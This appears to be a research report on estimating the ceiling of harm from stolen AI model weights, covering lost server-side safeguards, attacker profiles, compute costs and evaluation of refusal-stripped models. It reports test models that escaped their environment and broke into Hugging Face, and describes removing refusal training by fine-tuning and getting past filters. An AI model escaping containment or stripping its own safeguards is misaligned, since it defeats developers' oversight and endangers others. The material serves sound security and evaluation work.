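# Estimating what a thief could do with stolen AI model weights

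## What changes when an attacker holds the weights

The strongest commercial AI models run on computers that their developers or the developers' cloud partners control. Customers send and receive text over the internet but never get a copy of the model. Developers test these models for dangerous skills, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and use the results to decide how heavily to guard the models. Much of that testing measures what a person with an account could do by typing requests. Someone who stole the model itself could do a good deal more with it, and estimating how much more requires separate measurements.

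An attacker who steals a language model's weights gets a very large file of numbers. The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic, and the weights are the numbers in that arithmetic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as parameters that represent the strength of connection between the network's nodes. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output is useful, so they contain what the model has learned. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only inference compute and the architecture to use the model. Inference compute, the computing spent on running a model, is cheap compared with training, and RAND put it at under half a cent per thousand tokens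 (pieces of words). The architecture is the layout of the network, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights.

Customers, by contrast, have API access. Their software reaches the model through an interface on the developer's servers, and the developer can filter, log or refuse whatever passes through it.

A model's performance also depends on what people do with it after training. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a comparatively small amount of data or practice. They can also build a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and repeated turns, so that it can run code, read the error message and try again. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through these methods or better prompting. Evaluators who do it badly will report a model as weaker than it is. The elicitation gap is the difference between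 the performance they obtained and the best that a given actor could obtain.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and for dangerous skills the tasks have to stand in for the real harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, describes a study in which researchers asked people without expertise to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Some had a leading AI model and the others had only the internet. The group with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. (Odds differ from chances, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a little over half of the other group.) Comparing the model with the internet isolates marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools already allow. This task involved only writing, however.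 When 153 people attempted the laboratory work itself, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed its several stages.

Developers compare such results with thresholds, which are levels of capability at which their own policies call for stronger protection. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the threshold is the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic scientific education. Anthropic had not established that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but it applied the stronger protections because its tests could not rule that out.

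### Protections that stay behind on the server

Several layers stand between a customer and a hosted model, and Anthropic describes its own in enough detail to go through them.

Claude Opus 4's filters are separate language models that Anthropic trained to monitor inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful text, at first only text related to biological weapons. Because the filters run alongside the model, a thief can simply run the model without them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model itself.

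Account checks determine who may connect to a model and on what terms. For example, Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain filters after verifying that they are legitimate and reasonably secure and have followed its rules. These checks don't restrict a thief, who can run the stolen model without an account.

Logs let a developer review conversations after they happen. Anthropic's offline monitors check past conversations with better detectors than the live filters have time to run, and they catch some of what the filters missed, though too late to stop it. This review probably matters more than it seems to, because logs can reveal misuse that takes place over many exchanges. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that a model would contribute to a weapon mostly in this way, by helping with slow processes over repeated exchanges. If the weights were stolen, only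 the thief could log the conversations, so the developer could not review them.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make in a given time, and a ban closes the account. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists both among the reasons why hosted models in principle face fewer kinds of threat. A customer who attempts a forbidden task ten thousand times runs a small risk of losing the account each time. A thief who holds the weights has no account to lose and can retry as often as the hardware budget allows.

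When someone finds a new jailbreak (a way of prompting that bypasses a model's restrictions), Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters against it within days to weeks. A stolen copy doesn't get these updates, so any jailbreak that worked on the unfiltered model at the time of the theft keeps working.

As a last resort, the developer can withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o and restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way because it published the weights, which people download more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

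Stealing the weights therefore removes all the outer safeguards at once, without further work by the thief. One experimental measure, hardware locking, might still work. It ties a model to particular secure chips so that a copy will not run anywhere else. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether this can be made practical, and expect it to help only in niche applications at best.

An incident in July 2026 showed how the same difference affects defenders. Models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face wanted AI help to analyse the attack. Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* recounts that the company first tried commercial models behind APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the evidence consisted of real attack commands and working exploits. Hugging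 Face then got its answers from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights for download), which it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that this also kept the attacker's data inside the company's environment. A thief running stolen weights would likewise avoid the provider's guardrails and keep their data on their own machines.

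### Protections that travel with the file

Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, so a thief takes them too. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes a usable test for telling the two kinds of safeguard apart. A part belongs to the model if the system needs it to produce output and it is a lasting piece of the configuration rather than a passing state of the computation. Weights qualify, while a search tool that fetches outside documents has no learned parameters and does not.

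The most common safeguard built into the weights is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. The model still has the underlying knowledge, and a thief can usually get at it with a little malicious fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning that aims to remove refusals or raise dangerous skills. Developers can also try to make a model forget a subject after training, which researchers call unlearning, or keep the subject out of the training data from the start. Keeping it out seems the most durable measure, since further training cannot restore knowledge the model never had. But Tse and colleagues point out that a model ignorant of a subject can still use dangerous information supplied with the question.

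All of these safeguards take the thief some effort to remove, and how much has to be measured by experiment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief who has stripped the safeguards can pass the result on, and whoever receives it has nothing left to remove. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the security of the weights as a support for the safeguards on the deployed model, because somebody who gets the weights can often fine-tune those safeguards away.

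What a thief can do also depends on which version of the model they steal. A developer may hold several, including the raw network before any refusal training and perhaps a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with every request so that evaluators can measure skill without refusals interfering. A thief who takes either of these can skip the work of removing refusals.

### Theft compared with open release

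There is hardly any direct evidence about what thieves do with weights. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND, writing earlier, counted one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the most capable of its day, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both statements can be true if a leak doesn't count as a theft, but anyone who downloaded leaked files without permission had the same access to the weights as a thief.

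Some incidents that sound like weight theft involve no loss of weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported that outsiders had gained access to a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, apparently by guessing where it was located. Unauthorized use of a running model is serious, but it lasts only until the host cuts off access. Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers, which transfers skills but not the original weights. US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

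The main evidence therefore comes from open-weight models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the same technical freedom as someone who steals a closed one. Both can retrain the model, build tools around it and run it unobserved, and neither a release nor a theft can be undone. Researchers can therefore do what a thief would do, using a published model, and measure the result. The comparison needs care because the circumstances differ in ways that raise or lower the estimate.

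One difference between a theft and a public release is who gets the weights. A release reaches everyone at once, from people who only run what they download to groups with the staff and hardware of an AI developer. A theft begins with a single holder, who is unlikely to be a novice if they could break into a leading AI company. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team could strip the safeguards from a published model and re-release it for people who could never have done the work themselves. A thief could do the same with stolen weights, quickly making them available to everyone.

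Published and stolen weights also differ in what comes with the file. A developer that publishes weights wants people to use them, so it normally supplies the details needed to run them, whereas a thief may get little beyond the weights themselves. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast weights, which a company can isolate as a single digital object, with the know-how behind them, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The weights reveal only some of that know-how. If the developer wrote its software for specialised chips, such as Google's TPUs, a thief without those chips may have to rewrite it and will probably run the model less efficiently at first. Even for published models, Tse and colleagues judge that serving and fine-tuning the largest ones takes enough computing and expertise to confine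 this risk mainly to well-resourced actors. These obstacles would probably only delay a state, but they could stop a small group from using the model.

Other people improve open models, sometimes in unwelcome ways. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A thief who keeps the weights secret gets none of this help except general methods and tools that carry over from one model to another.

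These points suggest that open-weight studies overstate how easily a thief could start using a stolen model. Two others suggest that the studies understate the threat. A stolen model is likely to be stronger than the published ones, which trailed the closed frontier by 6 to 12 months in the estimates Casper and colleagues cite. Experiments on open models may therefore miss skills that only the stolen one has. A developer that never meant to publish its weights has also had less reason to build protections into them, since it could rely on filters and logs outside the model. There is also less evidence than the number of open models would suggest. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

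### What a test of the product leaves open

Suppose testers try a thousand times to get weapons advice from a hosted model and fail every time. The model may lack useful knowledge, or it may have a great deal that good filters keep from users. The test result doesn't show which is true. The two cases are almost equally reassuring to a developer deciding whether to open the service to customers. They are very different after a theft, because the thief can run the model without the filters.

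Anthropic acknowledges this in a footnote to its own standard. The standard requires the company to show that attackers with realistic access are highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from the deployed system. Anthropic concedes in the footnote that such tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass once the weights are out, because fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily. Under Tse and colleagues' assessment rule, evaluators can judge a hosted model by the system as the provider runs it, but must judge open weights by what a well-resourced actor could extract from them. They conclude that a published model should count as crossing a given danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted one. The same reasoning applies to a model that somebody might steal.

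Some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, which lets customers retrain a hosted model without holding its weights. Researchers have used these services to break safeguards. A thief could do the same, but the developer would no longer be able to see the training data or close the account.

Evaluators can get closer to estimating what a thief could do by testing the model without its outer layers, or by using a helpful-only version. Many have done neither. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes earlier evaluations of dangerous capabilities and says that, as far as its researchers knew, nobody had combined them with an effort to remove the safeguards. But removing refusals only reveals skills the model already has. A thief can also train the model for the task, give it better tools and use far more computing power on each attempt, and may think of methods the evaluators did not.

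A ceiling is the highest performance that a thief with stated resources could get from a model by a stated date. Testing shows what the model can do, but setting a ceiling means claiming that nobody with those resources could get more from it by then.

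## Specifying the thief: skill, money, compute and data

The most a thief could do with stolen weights depends on the thief as much as on the model. A student with a home computer could not load the weights of a leading model, while a national laboratory could spend months retraining it. If an evaluator reports this ceiling without describing the thief it assumes, nobody can check the figure or decide what to do about it.

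The description of the thief has to cover several resources, because plenty of one doesn't always make up for a lack of another. Machine-learning skill determines whether the thief can get the model running, train it further and fix what goes wrong. Domain skill is knowledge of the harmful task, such as virology or network intrusion. The thief needs it to tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, and to collect material worth training on. Training data should have its own entry because a thief with many chips but no good examples may gain very little from the chips.

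Money pays for people, equipment and computing power, but computing power needs its own figure because a thief with enough money may still be unable to get the chips. Time matters because a thief who needs results within a month can try far fewer approaches than one with two years. A need for secrecy makes almost everything harder. A group hiding from the police cannot advertise for engineers or ask a cloud provider for help with an unusual job, while a state working on its own territory has much less to fear.

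Finally, the thief may have access to other AI models. These can write practice problems, grade answers and debug the training code, so they supply some of the skill the thief lacks. They also affect marginal risk, because a stolen model adds little if the thief could already use one that is nearly as good.

### RAND's scale of attackers

The obvious starting point is a scale that RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government. It defines five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an attempt to steal weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied the same categories to the theft of technical know-how.

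| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security experience | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
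| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, with state backing | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND pairs each category with a security level. A developer at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers at OC3 and below. RAND is less confident about the top level, SL5, which requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most OC5 operations.

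The pairing gives an evaluator a first guess about the thief. If a developer really has SL3 security and somebody steals its weights, the thief was probably at OC4 or above. But these categories describe the break-in, while a ceiling estimates what the thief could do afterwards. The budgets cover the theft operation, not running or training the model. The staff are experts in computer security, espionage and physical entry. RAND doesn't specify how many of them can train a neural network or work with a biological virus, and an OC3 criminal gang might have nobody who can do either.

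RAND acknowledges that the scale combines several qualities into one number, including funding, expertise, staff and existing access. It also warns that the cost of an attack can mislead when the attacker is a state, because states build tools once and use them many times. A state operation with a $10 million budget may draw on equipment and software worth far more. The experts agreed much more about what weaker attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5, the most likely thieves of a well-guarded model.

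### The adversaries that developers have assumed

The adversaries that developers have described are closer to what is needed to estimate a ceiling. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release by imitating an attacker who retrains it. Their attacker understands machine learning, can collect data on harmful subjects and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which scores for a model's attempts at tasks guide changes to its weights. But this attacker could not have built a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

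That last limit makes sense for a published model, because anyone who could build an equally good model would gain little by downloading it. It is less suitable for theft, because a state laboratory might be able to build a model like last year's best and still gain a great deal by stealing this year's.

Wallace and colleagues gave their imaginary attacker some help that a real one would lack. They used OpenAI's own training software, its most effective internal methods and several private datasets. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, plant errors in laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. A thief without these advantages would probably get less from the same money. But a seven-figure budget is far below what a state could spend.

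In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic pays more attention to what the attacker knows about weapons, and the adversary it considers changes with the threshold. For known chemical and biological weapons, the company still worries about people with a basic scientific education. For new weapons that could cause a catastrophe, it considers a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. For models that could automate research on a large scale, Anthropic extends its concern to users backed by the most powerful states.

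OpenAI specifies the attacker's computing budget and skill with models but does not require a biologist who could carry out the attack, while Anthropic specifies scientists and money but gives no figure for chips or machine-learning engineers. An evaluator could combine the two descriptions into a team with recent PhDs in the dangerous field, competent machine-learning engineers and a few million dollars, though this team would be stronger than either OpenAI's attacker or Anthropic's well-resourced team.

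The baseline for comparison also varies. Wallace and colleagues measured gpt-oss against the other models available in 2025, while Anthropic suggests judging whether a team would need the specialist if the only AI models were the best of 2023. With a fixed baseline like Anthropic's, a dangerous skill still counts even if several newer models share it. A moving baseline better shows what one particular theft would add.

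OpenAI's high-risk threshold for biology is about how much a model helps novices, but in the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues note that some of their datasets probably took more expertise to assemble than a novice has. One way to make sense of this is to suppose that an expert improves the model and a novice then uses it. An estimate would need to describe both people, and shouldn't limit the model's performance to what the novice could have achieved alone.

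### Who ends up with the weights

Good security filters out weak thieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 amateurs and ten state teams try to steal a model every year. With poor security, one in 100 amateurs and nine of the ten state teams might succeed, so amateurs would account for ten of the 19 thefts. If the developer improves its security until only one in 100,000 amateurs and one in ten state teams succeed, amateurs account for only about one theft in 100. The developer has prevented most thefts, but the average successful thief is now much more dangerous.

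This selection effect is a reason not to base the estimate on a novice. It is also a reason to be careful when a developer points out that most of its attackers are unsophisticated, because most attackers never get the weights and the estimate concerns only those who do.

Insiders are the clearest exception to this effect. RAND puts them in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against criminal hacking groups, even though an insider has far fewer resources. A disgruntled researcher may know the model's architecture and training software better than any foreign agency, but have no money, no biologist to help and nowhere to run the model. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk. SL2 security isn't meant to stop them at all, and RAND names them among the biggest risks to a developer at that level.

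Attackers may also need less skill than the value of the target suggests. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give someone full remote control of a device. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about stealing know-how, and the experts thought even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems, since these attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. Know-how is harder to guard than weights, so this finding applies only partly to weight theft. The outsiders who reportedly got into Anthropic's Mythos model don't seem to have needed a state's resources either, though they did not copy it.

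Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that thieves who cannot use stolen know-how may sell it to somebody who can. The same is true of weights. A hacker who cannot run the model at all might sell it to a team with a data centre, so the thief's own limits don't guarantee that little can be done with the stolen weights.

Less capable people can also get the weights from the thief, who might publish them out of principle, post them by accident or sell cheap copies. They would not need to break in themselves. In the one or two leaks that RAND counts, models similarly became available to people who could never have trained or stolen them. Later holders also benefit from any work that a more skilled group has already done on the model. The evaluator should therefore describe whoever uses the weights and whoever may have prepared them, as well as the thief.

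### What it costs to run a stolen model

Running a large model requires enough memory to hold the weights. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their sizes, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 gives an idea of the scale. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and stores most of them at 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the calculation is:

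2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The published file is larger, about 1.56 terabytes, because parts of the model use 16 bits per parameter. The computer also needs more memory to keep track of the text it is working on.

Most large models run on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. vLLM is a widely available program that runs models, and its installation guide *Kimi K3* calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs or eight comparable chips from AMD. Many companies rent out the closely related B300, which has 288 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight B300s has about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the weights and plenty of working memory.

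EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rental price of $10.85 an hour for a B300 GPU in late November 2026. At that price, a server with eight of them costs about $87 an hour, or $63,000 a month and $760,000 a year if it runs continuously. A comparison by Thunder Compute in October found list prices from $7.10 to $17.80 per GPU-hour across suppliers, so the same server could cost from $57 to $142 an hour.

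Even a thief with little money could afford to run the model for a while. $1,000, the whole budget of an OC1 operation, would pay for 11 or 12 hours. $10,000 would pay for nearly five days, which is enough time to ask a great many questions, and $1 million would pay for about 16 months. A small group would probably find it harder to get such a large model running properly, especially without the developer's code, and to find a supplier who won't ask what it is, than to pay for running it.

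Compression also affects the cost of running a stolen model. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, so it should lose little quality when compressed. If a thief took a model of the same size at 16 bits per parameter, the weights would occupy 5.6 terabytes and need three B300 servers, at about $260 an hour. The thief could compress the model but might lose some performance, in which case an evaluator who tested only the full version would slightly overestimate what the thief could do.

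A thief's cost per token depends on how busy the server is. Moonshot charges customers $15 per million output tokens. To match that on an $87-an-hour server, a thief would have to generate about 1,600 tokens per second. A single conversation at 100 tokens per second would cost around $240 per million, sixteen times the customer's price. Running many attempts at once makes each token much cheaper. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that running open models on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the hardware is always fully occupied. That range covers a selection of models and may be too low for one as large as Kimi K3. Still, stolen weights are most economical for someone who wants a huge number of attempts, which is also the use a developer would be most likely to notice on its own servers.

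### What a million dollars of training buys

Training compute can conveniently be measured in hours on an H100, an older Nvidia GPU. A reasonable estimate of the rental price is $3 an hour. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) found a median advertised rate of $3.53 in October, compared with the $2.74 transaction price, and EconoTimes gave a price of $2.95 in late November. At $3 an hour, a million dollars buys about 333,000 H100-hours.

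An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations (additions and multiplications) per second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Real training runs reach only part of that maximum, because the chips spend time moving data and waiting for each other. At 40% utilisation:

333,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

A standard rule converts this into an amount of text. The compute C that training requires is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how each parameter should change. For a model with N = 50 billion, the budget covers

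D = 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> ÷ (6 × 50 billion) ≈ 1.6 trillion tokens.

Many current models are divided into sections called experts and use only some of them at a time, so N is smaller than the model's total size. Kimi K3 activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so the same million dollars would train it on roughly 760 billion tokens. Its total size still determines how much memory it needs.

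Memory makes training harder to arrange than the cost alone suggests. Adjusting every parameter with ordinary methods takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, to hold the weights and the running calculations used to update them. For 2.8 trillion parameters, that is about 45 terabytes, the memory of about 560 H100s. The million dollars would pay for about 25 days on that many. Methods that train a small set of added parameters need much less memory, though they may not achieve as much.

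A thief may also struggle to rent hundreds of connected GPUs at short notice. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that helps AI companies find rentals, compares the search for a cluster to buying drugs. States can run into shortages too. EconoTimes reported in November that Nvidia had told its partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries as the US tightened controls on Chinese access to advanced chips. A budget in dollars is therefore only an upper limit on the compute a thief gets.

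A thief who had the chips would still need to find enough text to train on. Using RAND's estimate of four tokens for every three words, 1.6 trillion tokens is equivalent to about 240 million scientific papers of 5,000 words each. Far less useful text than that exists on any one dangerous subject, so a thief who just wanted to train the model on everything relevant would run out of text long before running out of money.

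Reinforcement learning can get around the shortage of text, because the model produces its own attempts, but the same money buys far less training. In ordinary training, the computer processes a whole passage at once and corrects the model's prediction at every token. In reinforcement learning, the model must first write each attempt one token at a time, which leaves much of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle. Tasks that involve browsing the web or running programs may leave the chips idle for longer. A long attempt may yield only a single piece of information, whether it succeeded. The model learns almost nothing from tasks on which it always succeeds or always fails.

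Suppose utilisation falls to 10%, each attempt is 50,000 tokens long, and generating and then learning from a token takes eight operations per active parameter instead of six. A million dollars then buys about 300 billion tokens with the 50-billion-parameter model, enough for 6 million attempts, or 16 at each of about 370,000 tasks. The thief therefore gets about 6 million scores, compared with 1.6 trillion corrections from ordinary training. This is a rough calculation with illustrative assumptions, and a well-engineered system might do several times better.

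The comparison doesn't mean the 6 million scores are worth less, because they reward the model for completing the task, which is what the thief wants, and build on skills it already has. But the thief needs suitable tasks and a reliable way to grade them. A program can check whether an attempt to break into a test computer worked, but checking whether a virus would grow requires a laboratory. In biology, a lack of data and domain skill may therefore limit the thief well before a seven-figure computing budget runs out.

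### Three profiles

Three profiles seem enough to cover the main cases. A small group represents people who might obtain a leaked or cheaply sold copy. A funded team combines OpenAI's attacker with Anthropic's well-resourced team, and is probably the most useful to test because evaluators can imitate it on a realistic budget. A state programme is the most likely thief of well-guarded weights, but few evaluators could match its resources, so most would have to estimate the limits of what it could do partly by extrapolating.

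The amounts are round numbers, and all are for using the model after the theft. An evaluator with better information about likely thieves should change them. The operation counts do not depend on the model, but the other compute figures assume the prices above and a model about the size of Kimi K3.

| | Small group | Funded team | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it gets the weights | Leak, cheap resale or a friend inside the company | Criminal hacking, an insider or purchase | Its own intelligence operation |
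| Version of the model | Possibly stripped and trained by someone more skilled | As stolen | As stolen, perhaps with code and know-how |
| Machine-learning skill | Can follow instructions and run existing software | About ten engineers, able to do reinforcement learning | Hundreds of specialists, able to build a strong model themselves |
| Domain skill | Undergraduate science or equivalent | Recent PhDs | Leading experts and working laboratories |
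| Money | $10,000 | $5 million | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Compute | One eight-GPU server for nearly five days | $1 million of training (5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations) and one eight-GPU server all year | $100 million of training (5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations) and many servers, if it can get the chips |
| Training data | Public material | Public material and examples written by its own experts | Also secret research and new experiments |
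| Time | Three months | One year | Two years or more |
| Need for secrecy | High, from police and suppliers | High, from police and suppliers | Low at home, higher when buying abroad |
| Other AI models | Public services and open-weight models | The same, used to write and grade training tasks | The same, and its own models |

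## Measuring the model with its built-in safeguards undone

To estimate the most a thief could do with stolen weights, evaluators have to undo the safeguards built into them, as a thief would, and then measure what the model can do.

Refusals are so easy to remove that they hardly affect the upper limit on what a thief could do with the model. Depriving the model of dangerous knowledge might lower that limit for some thieves, though researchers have tested this only against small attacks.

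### The price of removing refusals

Researchers found in 2023 that refusal training is fragile. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises two of the results. Qi and colleagues weakened models' refusals by fine-tuning them on a few harmful examples, and found that even harmless data weakened refusals somewhat. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. The computing cost less than $200, which is under 2% of the small group's $10,000.

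Larger models cost more to work on. A server big enough for Kimi K3 costs about $2,100 a day at the rental price used earlier, so a beginner's mistakes could get expensive. But size alone doesn't seem to prevent people from removing refusals, since they have done it with Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters.

Other researchers have tried to build refusals that survive tampering. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two such defences on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Simple, well-known attacks raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from under 10% to between 16% and 96%. One defence held up considerably better than the other, but both left the harmful knowledge in the model. The protected models were also generally worse at following ordinary instructions. A company that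 sells access to its model would probably be reluctant to accept that to protect against a theft that may never happen.

These percentages measure how often the models complied with a request. Another model graded each answer as harmful or not, but a harmful grade doesn't show that anyone could have used the answer. An attack on refusals could therefore have a 96% success rate on a model with very little knowledge.

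A thief who wants to use a stolen model for hacking may have hardly any safeguards to remove. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, and the testers got past those refusals with little effort.

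### Testing a version that doesn't refuse

Measuring what a thief would have usually starts with a helpful-only model. Wallace and colleagues made one from gpt-oss before training it further in biology and hacking. The helpful-only version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

In one biology test, Wallace and colleagues asked gpt-oss for long written answers about how an attack might be planned. The released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After they removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than human experts. Reading the original zero as a lack of knowledge would therefore have been badly wrong.

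The released model showed substantial refusals on only one of the four main biology tests. The others used mostly harmless questions about laboratory work, so refusal training made little difference to the scores. This is a problem for evaluators because a model with its refusals intact is most likely to look weak on the tests that come closest to the real harm. An evaluator who avoids refusals by asking only harmless questions has to argue that the answers predict performance on the harmful ones.

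Switching off a model's outer filters doesn't produce a helpful-only model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, disabled system-level safeguards on the closed American models they compared with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Any refusal training would still be in the weights unless the developer also supplied a version without it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. Someone who stole one of those American models would have a much more capable model for such attacks than someone who downloaded K3.

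Outside evaluators usually depend on the developer for a helpful-only version of a closed model. They can make their own from open weights, but the developer may not have published figures to compare their results with. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Meta generally published no numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

A developer's own helpful-only model may be somewhat better than one a thief could make, because the developer has the original training data and engineers who know the model well. Testing it may therefore overestimate what a thief could do, which is the safer error when estimating an upper limit. The overestimate is probably small, because removing the safeguards takes few resources.

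### Checking that the removal did no damage

Removing refusals changes the weights, and doing it badly can make the model worse at everything. If evaluators don't notice, they will report the damaged model's score as the most a thief could achieve.

The basic check is to give the original and the helpful-only version the same harmless tasks, which both should be willing to attempt. If the helpful-only version does noticeably worse, something has gone wrong. The difficulty is that small losses are hard to see. Suppose each version answers 200 questions and gets about 80% right. The standard error of each score, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

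√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 4 points, so the helpful-only version could appear to lose almost 8 points by chance. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take around 3,200 questions.

Comparing the versions question by question gives a much more precise estimate from the same questions. On most questions, both versions will be right or both will be wrong, and these questions add no noise to the difference. If the versions disagree on ten of the 200 questions, with the original right on seven and the helpful-only version right on three, the estimated loss is 2 points with a standard error of about 1.6. This result doesn't prove there was any loss, but it makes a large one unlikely.

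The harmless tasks should resemble the dangerous ones. A model could keep its score on general science questions but lose some of its ability in molecular biology, particularly if the people removing the refusals worked mostly with biological requests. Long tasks with tools need their own check, because a loss of reliability that hardly shows in a single answer can ruin a job with a hundred steps. At 99% reliability per step, the model completes all hundred about 37% of the time, and at 98% only about 13%.

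If the check finds damage, evaluators should try again with more care, as a thief would. Until they succeed, they can use the original model's score for any group of tasks it doesn't refuse. They shouldn't choose the better version separately for each task, because that would also pick up lucky guesses.

### Telling refusal from inability

Evaluators also need to record whether each failure was a refusal or a failed attempt, because only a failed attempt is evidence that the model can't do the task. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, refuses 40, and tries but fails at 30. Its raw score is 30%. Leaving out the refused tasks gives 30 out of 60, or 50%. But the model might have solved all 40 refused tasks or none of them, so its true score without refusals could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

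The 50% is a good guess only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the others. They may well be harder, since the most explicitly harmful tasks could also be the most demanding. Evaluators can find out by running the refused tasks on the helpful-only version.

Some answers are hard to label. A model may open with a warning and then help in full, or it may agree to help and then give an answer too vague to use. The vague answer could be a polite refusal or the best the model can do, so someone who knows the subject has to read it. If the helpful-only version gives the same vague answer, inability is the more likely explanation.

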